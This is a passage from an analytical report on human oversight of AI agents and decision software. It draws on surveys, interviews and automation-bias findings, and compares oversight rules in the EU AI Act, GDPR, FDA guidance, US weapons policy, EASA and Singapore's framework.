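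That last plan is hard to take literally. If an agent produces 1,000 outputs a day and each takes two minutes to check, a company needs more than four full-time reviewers for that agent. Blake (2026) reports in *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* that 62% of large enterprises now deploy agents. Many companies would therefore have to hire those reviewers or quietly check less.

One answer option in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q3 2025* (2025) combines two views. It begins "We are not yet comfortable with autonomous agents" and then says that the company will require a human in the loop. An executive who is comfortable with agents but still wants someone to review them would agree with only the second part. KPMG also advises companies on adopting and governing AI, so it benefits if clients see both a large opportunity and a need for controls.

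The strictest limits on AI agents appear in a May 2026 survey of 60 senior technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. According to PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let agents look up information but not act on it. No company fully allowed autonomous action. Only 5% of retailers let agents act at all, and those required human approval.

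These percentages come from very few companies. If the 60 divide evenly among the three industries, 5% of retailers is one firm. Even if the sample were random, a result of zero out of 60 would be consistent with a true share of up to about 5%. The answers also describe what companies allow today, which isn't the same as what their executives want. For example, all the wholesalers limited AI to look-up access, but they were the most likely to name semi-autonomous AI as their goal for the next five years.

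### The reasons people give

Many people in these studies want to keep control of a decision because they will have to answer for it. Lee and colleagues heard this most clearly from bank staff whose software approves or refuses loans. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one said. Another could only apologize after the software approved one customer's loan and refused that customer's friend, who was in a very similar position. Lee and colleagues call this an *accountability-authority asymmetry* because the software has the authority but the worker remains accountable. This finding supports the earlier argument that an approver needs real power to reject a plan.

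Responsibility doesn't always make people more independent, though. A recruiting director said that once the AI makes a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." An emergency manager might also find it safer to follow a planner's bad order than to explain their own decision if it turned out badly.

Local knowledge is a different kind of reason, because it affects whether the decision will be right. Bankers described customers who went bankrupt after a medical emergency or a natural disaster, which the software didn't seem to take into account. The engineers' unwritten rules are another example. Like the manager's phone call to the nursing home, such knowledge helps only while the planner lacks it.

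Almost every group complained about opacity, but they asked for different things. Doctors wanted explanations they could check against their own reasoning. Bankers needed explanations they could pass on to customers, such as what to change before applying again. Staff whose shifts the software assigned wanted to see patterns over weeks, because a single assignment couldn't show whether the same person always got the best station. A county that buys an "explainable" planner should therefore ask who can use its explanations, since a resident who phones in needs a different one than a manager does.

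The interviewees talked about facing a customer or a patient, not about lawsuits. The closest evidence of concern about legal liability comes from KPMG, which reports that 75% of leaders put security, compliance and auditability among the most critical requirements for using agents. Companies may worry about liability on behalf of employees who don't mention it, or the interviewers may not have asked.

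Professional identity also matters to practitioners. Greenberg and Anderson found many emergency managers concerned that AI could erode the knowledge, experience and empathy that their work depends on. One state official called the job "a team sport, a people sport". Most weren't very afraid of losing their jobs, since their offices already have so few staff. In Lee and colleagues' interviews, a worker at a restaurant or shop chain missed talking to managers and colleagues after software took over the scheduling. More accurate software wouldn't resolve these concerns, because people can lose these parts of their work even when the software works well.

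### Who wants AI to do more

People who want agents to have more autonomy are often in situations where a human decision is less valuable or a mistake does less harm. Engineers let agents start on small changes because they can undo them. Some of the Singapore participants wanted an agent to speak for them because they had nobody else to do it.

Another motive is that staff depend on one another's work. A supply chain analyst told Lee and colleagues that when staff ignore the AI's instructions, "it breaks everything for everyone else." The argument for obeying an aircraft collision-avoidance system is similar, because one pilot acting on their own judgement can defeat the coordination. But the analyst's software scheduled work, and its users had no way to check whether its instructions were good.

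Some emergency managers also want AI to do more than advise. The 40 uses that Greenberg and Anderson list include automating internal notifications and parts of the alert process. They also include having AI check people's actions against set criteria, whereas people usually check the AI. An AI planner in that role could warn the manager that an order sends cars onto a closed road, and the manager could still overrule it.

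### How much a preference proves

An emergency manager's request for the final say may be only weak evidence that an AI planner is worse than the manager. Suppose 95% of managers would ask for the final say if the planner were worse than they are, and 80% would ask even if it were better, because they value their authority or have never used such a planner. A county that thought both possibilities equally likely should raise its estimate of the chance that the planner is worse from 50% to about 54% after one manager asks. Asking 50 managers would help less than it seems to, because they share the same training and many of the same reasons for asking.

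Accounts from practitioners who have seen the software fail deserve more weight. The banker with the two similar customers and the engineer whose agent explained the requirements correctly and then left some out were both describing specific faults. The Markle Foundation describes emergency managers' concerns about AI as "professional discipline", which may well be right, but a manager who simply wanted to stay in charge could raise the same concerns.

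One way to separate the two motives is to compare people who gain authority from the software with people who lose it. Lee and colleagues' interviews include a small example. The supply chain analyst, who saw how one person's deviation affected everyone else's work, wanted staff to follow the AI. The worker at the chain said that staff complied after an inspector visited, then went back to doing what they wanted. Each view suits its holder's position, which doesn't make either view wrong but is a reason to ask for evidence of errors as well as opinions.

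People's answers can also change quickly. PYMNTS (2025) reported that 98% of the leaders it surveyed wouldn't give agents "action-level access to core systems". PYMNTS (2026) reported that the share of chief product officers refusing agents "meaningful autonomy" fell from 98.3% in August 2025 to 63.3% in November. Those percentages match 59 and 38 people out of 60. A drop that large is very unlikely to be chance, but it could reflect a change of mind, different respondents or a different question. The stricter answers from May 2026 came from other executives in other industries, so they don't show that opinion became stricter again.

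In the Singapore workshops, some participants changed their minds within minutes. The agent's recommendation matched the participant's own choice in 56 of 75 decisions. In nine of the other 19, the participant said afterwards that the agent's opposite recommendation fitted what they wanted. Sim and colleagues' headline figure of 86.7% agreement includes those nine. The agent may have helped people notice what they cared about, or it may have talked them out of it with a fluent argument. A decision this personal has no correct answer that could show which happened.

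Growing trust in an agent doesn't prove that the trust is justified. Claude Code users give the agent more freedom as they gain experience, and Felder and colleagues cite a study in which developers who saw more code from agents approved more of it and commented less. Those developers may have learned that the agent was reliable or simply stopped checking its code. One person Felder and colleagues interviewed blamed repeated confirmation requests for a habit of pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes."

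Preferences matter even when they are weak evidence of an AI planner's accuracy. A manager who distrusts the planner may ignore a good warning, and residents may reasonably care who orders them out of their homes. Some staff will use AI whatever the policy is. Greenberg and Anderson found that some emergency managers or their staff already use chatbots through personal accounts, and participants worried that less experienced colleagues wouldn't catch the chatbots' errors.

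A county could get more informative answers by asking about particular steps under stated conditions. For example, it could tell its managers that the planner has handled 200 simulated fires on the ridge with one false alarm and no misses, then ask whether the planner should alert the 60 homes below the ridge if the manager hasn't answered within two minutes. The county could then ask the same question about sending half the town through the canyon, where the simulator is much less reliable. If managers give the same answer to both, they are probably expressing a general view of AI. The county should ask again after a drill in which the planner makes a mistake, and compare the answers with what the managers did when the mistake happened.

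## What laws and sector rules require

A county must obey the law whatever its managers prefer. Most rules on human oversight describe the powers a person must have over the software, but hardly any set a minimum share of bad plans that the person must stop.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers AI in general, but as *Regulating AI Agents* explains, most of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of a product that certain EU safety laws already regulate, or if its maker intends it for use in one of eight listed areas.

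The EU AI Act classifies systems as high-risk based on their intended use, which is only a rough guide to the stakes. Software that decides which ambulances go out first is high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes dispatching emergency services. Software that only suggests evacuation zones might not be, although a badly drawn zone could lead to more deaths than a late ambulance. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

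Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
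- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

A manager could have all of these powers and still approve the fortieth request of the night without checking it. The last power, to halt the system in a safe state, may also be impossible to provide, since a half-finished evacuation has no safe state.

Laws rarely mention automation bias. Article 14 does, but it requires only that overseers can stay aware of the bias. A warning might help, but someone who knows about a bias in general may still not notice it in a particular decision. The data analysts in the earlier trial rarely mentioned the agent that had swayed them.

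The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for organisations that use a high-risk system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. A county that did all this would have a trained manager and a long list of approvals, but no evidence of how many bad orders the manager had missed. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes companies with even less evidence, which point to an organisational chart and assume that it proves human oversight.

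The Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to declare how accurate those systems are, but it doesn't require anyone to report the accuracy of the people who oversee them.

As of December 2026, these high-risk duties don't yet bind anyone. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The legislators' main reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The standards matter a great deal for Article 14, because its text doesn't define effective oversight. A system already on the market when the duties start generally won't have to meet them unless its design changes significantly.

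The same amendments weakened a duty to make sure staff understand AI. Organisations must now take steps to support this understanding, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Legislators wanted to spare smaller companies the cost. High-risk systems must still have trained overseers.

### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is because a wrong match can have serious consequences, according to the Act's explanatory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

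How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each catches half of the wrong matches and their errors are independent, together they catch 75%. But if 40% of the wrong matches are such close lookalikes that nobody could tell the faces apart in the photographs, two reviewers who each still catch half overall will together catch only about 58%, even if their other errors are independent. Requiring them to check separately stops one from copying the other, but it doesn't help either of them identify the lookalikes.

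The rule also has a large exception for police, border, migration or asylum work where EU or national law considers applying it disproportionate. Such an exception could cover police like those in Detroit who arrested a man on a false match. Article 26 provides a partial substitute. When police use the technology on recordings to search for a particular suspect, they usually need authorisation within 48 hours, either from a judicial authority or from an administrative one whose binding decisions a court can review. They also can't make a decision that harms someone's legal position based on the match alone.

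### When a score amounts to a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

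Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign whatever the software produces. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice closed a related gap in the SCHUFA case (*Case C-634/21*, 2023). SCHUFA is a German company that gives lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also replied that its customers made the actual decisions.

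The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. It also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't owe anyone an explanation, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

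This makes SCHUFA one of the few legal tests that depend on how much the software influences the result. A bank employee's formal approval of each loan doesn't change the outcome of the test if the score has already determined the decision. The court gave no percentage for "strongly". Agreement between employee and score would be a poor measure, because a careful employee may agree with an accurate score. A better measure would be how often decisions change when only the software's advice changes, which the coin flips made it possible to observe in the trial with analysts.

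Most evacuation orders cover zones and don't assess individuals, so Article 22 probably wouldn't apply to them. It might apply to an AI planner that used health records to rank residents for wheelchair transport, particularly if the dispatcher always followed the ranking.

The EU is revising the GDPR. An early draft by the member states dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed on their position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that negotiations come next. Article 22 stays as it is until those negotiations finish.

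### Medical advice that a clinician can check

Whether US law treats medical software as a medical device depends partly on whether health professionals can check its recommendations. In 2016, Congress excluded some software from the legal definition of a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To be excluded, software must meet four criteria, which Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) summarise. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals. It must work with medical information, and it must support or give recommendations to a health professional. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

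Software that meets all four criteria can go on sale without FDA review. In effect, the clinician's ability to check the advice replaces the agency's review of the product. But the criterion on checking advice requires only that the software be intended to make such checks possible. A maker can meet it by showing the guidelines and patient data behind a recommendation, without measuring whether busy doctors read them or notice errors.

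In 2022, the FDA treated clinical software for time-critical decisions as a device. JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* explains that the agency believed urgency increases automation bias because the user can't properly consider other information.

The 2026 guidance keeps most of this approach but moves it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that urgency now counts under the criterion on independent review, where it seems to belong. The National Law Review adds that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is. (The agency replaced its January 6 version with another on January 29, and neither is binding, though the criteria in the law are.)

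The FDA hasn't defined "time-critical", so makers have to guess what it means. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, one of the FDA's examples of a device is software that predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. A doctor could read a patient's chart many times in 24 hours, but the same prediction might reach an emergency doctor who has two minutes, and the maker can't control which doctor sees it.

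Critics also complain, according to Cooley, that the FDA cites only one source, from 2004, for its concern about automation bias. That is weak support for a rule that determines which products need review. The concern still seems reasonable, given how many dangerous commands the coding testers approved when given quick yes-or-no requests.

Urgent software classified as a device is still allowed, but its maker generally has to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective, so more of the checking happens before anyone uses it. An implanted defibrillator, for instance, can detect a dangerous heart rhythm and deliver a shock without a doctor's approval, because a doctor couldn't respond in time.

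In 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a screening decision without a clinician reading the image. It checks eye photographs of people with diabetes for retinal damage. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested it in primary care clinics and had usable results from 819 patients. It caught 87.2% of those with more than mild damage and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the rest. The researchers had set minimum targets for both figures before the trial.

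These are a detection rate and a false alarm rate, and nobody has to measure either for a doctor who reviews the output of exempt software. The comparison is a little unfair because experts can establish the right answer for a photograph of a retina, but not for many treatment decisions. IDx-DR also has a narrow use. It refers patients with a positive result to an eye specialist and recommends that the others return in a year, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment and a later screening may catch a miss.

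### Weapons and nuclear decisions

Directive 3000.09 is the US military's policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or request the operator's input before continuing.

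To show compliance, the military tests the weapon under realistic conditions. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before units receive them. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive these approvals.

Some supervised defensive weapons don't need this senior review, including those that protect bases or crewed ships from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Air-defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis fit that description. Limited time is a good reason to let these systems act, but supervision doesn't always prevent mistakes, as when a Patriot shot down the British Tornado under its crew's supervision.

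"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. US officials defend this by saying that the right amount of human judgement differs between, for example, a missile-defence battery and a drone hunting for vehicles. They also say that human judgement can include decisions about where, when and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control of it. Campaigners for a treaty want "meaningful human control" instead, partly because a government can call almost any level of judgement appropriate. "Meaningful" is also vague, but it at least rules out approval that is only a formality.

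The directive governs weapons, so it doesn't directly regulate decision-support software such as the Maven Smart System. If software proposes a target and an officer approves it, the weapon used may be no more autonomous than an ordinary shell. The time the officer spends on the decision doesn't change the weapon's classification.

In their published accounts of the November 2024 talks between Presidents Biden and Xi in Lima, both governments affirmed that people should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement without inspections or an agreed definition of control. It covered only the decision itself, whereas Petrov's false alarm came from the warning system that would have informed such a decision. The United States had gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a person in the loop for actions critical to *informing*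 the president's decision as well as carrying it out. This wouldn't prevent a false alarm, but it makes it harder to argue that a fully automated warning is acceptable as long as a person gives the final order.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards, Trump said they had agreed that they needed "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

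Without a text, nobody can tell whether "involved" means approving each target, activating a weapon or writing its rules a year earlier. The statement may still be useful because officials can refer to it in later talks, but neither country has accepted a duty that an outsider could check.

### Levels for aircraft and checkpoints for agents

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, classifies AI by how authority is divided between the software and the person using it. Its 2024 guidance has six levels:

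| Level | What the AI does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Suggests decisions or actions | Makes every decision |
| 2A | Decides and acts within a fixed division of tasks | Oversees the AI and can override it |
| 2B | Works with the person towards a shared goal and can adjust who does what | Shares authority with the AI |
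| 3A | Decides and acts with little supervision | Can override it when necessary |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Can't override it |

The maker needs more evidence as the level rises and as the consequences of a failure get worse. The maker must define the conditions in which the system will work, show that the training data cover them, and test how people perform with the system. In 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for Levels 1 and 2 only. The AI Act also affects aviation indirectly, by requiring future aviation rules to take its high-risk requirements into account.

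Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy a large airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can prove that by flying, because it would take about three billion hours without such a failure to be 95% confident. So engineers combine tests of individual parts with backups and calculations of how failures could coincide. This method is difficult to apply to machine learning, because its errors may occur together in conditions that nobody tested.

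Regulators also test people. Airline pilots, for example, regularly face simulated failures while an examiner watches, and a pilot who handles them badly can't go straight back to work. These tests come closer to measuring how well a person works as a check than anything in Article 14, although pilots may expect an engine failure in the simulator more than a subtle error by an AI adviser.

The Singapore government's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, covers software that takes actions in many fields. It recommends that organisations limit in advance what an agent can access and do, and decide which actions need a person's approval, typically ones such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. This ties human oversight more closely to stakes and reversibility than the AI Act's list of uses does. The need for approval can also differ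 between two steps of the same plan, so a planner could book buses by itself but need approval to send cars into the canyon.

The framework also notes that reviewers suffer from automation bias and alert fatigue. It recommends training them to recognise common failures and auditing whether their oversight still works. It doesn't set a pass mark for the audit or name a regulator to inspect it, so an organisation could read through some old approvals and conclude that its oversight works.

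### Regulating presence or performance

The regimes use very different triggers but mostly accept similar evidence:

| Rule | What triggers it | What a person must be able to do | How an organisation shows compliance | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A listed use or a regulated product | Understand, override and stop the system | Design documents, trained overseers, logs | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
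| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with serious effects on someone | Intervene and change the decision | Evidence of a genuine review | In force |
| FDA criteria for decision support | Whether a clinician can review the advice | Check the basis for it | The software's design and stated purpose | Law in force, guidance non-binding |
| Directive 3000.09 | A weapon that selects and attacks targets | Exercise "appropriate" judgement | Realistic tests, senior approval | US military policy (2023 version) |
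| EASA levels | The AI's authority and the severity of a failure | Varies by level | Tests of the software and of people using it | Guidance, with formal specifications proposed |
| Singapore's framework | Use of an AI agent | Approve important actions | The organisation's own records and audits | Voluntary |

None of them requires an organisation to measure what share of harmful plans its reviewers stop. Of the official approaches, EASA's comes closest because it includes tests of people working with the system.

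Regulators have practical reasons for this. An inspector can check for a stop button before a product goes on sale, but a detection rate depends on the buyer's staff, their workload and the system's particular faults, and it may fall as people get used to the software. A single legal minimum detection rate would also be wrong for many uses. In the evacuation example, a reviewer who missed most harmful plans was still worth having when the stakes were high, but not when they were lower. Article 14 avoids this problem by requiring oversight proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

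The power to intervene also matters in its own right, because a manager who can't stop the planner can't prevent its errors, however alert they are. Requiring a stop button removes this way for oversight to fail, and the requirement is easy to meet.

Critics argue that organisations can meet these requirements without reducing harm. Green's survey, described earlier, found that oversight policies mostly required people to do things they can't do. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that reduces how often harm occurs and how severe it is. By that definition, a trained overseer with every power in Article 14 may still be ineffective. They consider the most serious danger to be oversight that gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, because it creates an illusion of control. The AI Act does require organisations to give overseers authority and support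 as well as appoint them, so much depends on whether inspectors check that overseers have that authority and support.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from longer-term oversight of the whole system, which often uses data from days or weeks. A manager who rejects one bad order may not notice that the planner is wrong about the same road every night. Someone who reads two weeks of logs could notice the error and have the map corrected. Most of the powers in Article 14 concern the person overseeing outputs in real time, although Article 26 also requires organisations to monitor a system and keep its logs.

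AI agents make the mismatch worse. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the AI Act suits systems whose risks stay fairly stable after they go on sale, and that its oversight rules fit poorly with software that people buy to avoid having to watch it. An agent may also fall outside the high-risk list. The paper describes one that ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The stakes were low, but a company could give similar software control of something more valuable and still be outside the list's eight areas.

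Rules in other fields already allow or require measuring human reviewers' performance. EU aviation security rules allow airports to train X-ray screeners by projecting images of fictional threats into scans of real bags, using a library of at least 6,000 images. Because the fictional threats are known in advance, the software can record how many each screener misses. US clinics that perform mammograms must follow up positive results and calculate how many cancers each doctor finds per 1,000 examinations.

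These examples show that measurement is possible, but the mammogram figures don't count missed cancers, and figures for an evacuation planner would have the same gap. A doctor who finds five cancers per 1,000 examinations may have missed one or ten, and the clinic may not learn which for years. Planted errors avoid this problem because their number is known. A regulator could require them in drills without setting a pass mark, and have each organisation report what its reviewers missed. A small town might run two drills a year, too few to estimate one manager's detection rate, so counties that use the same planner would have to pool their results.
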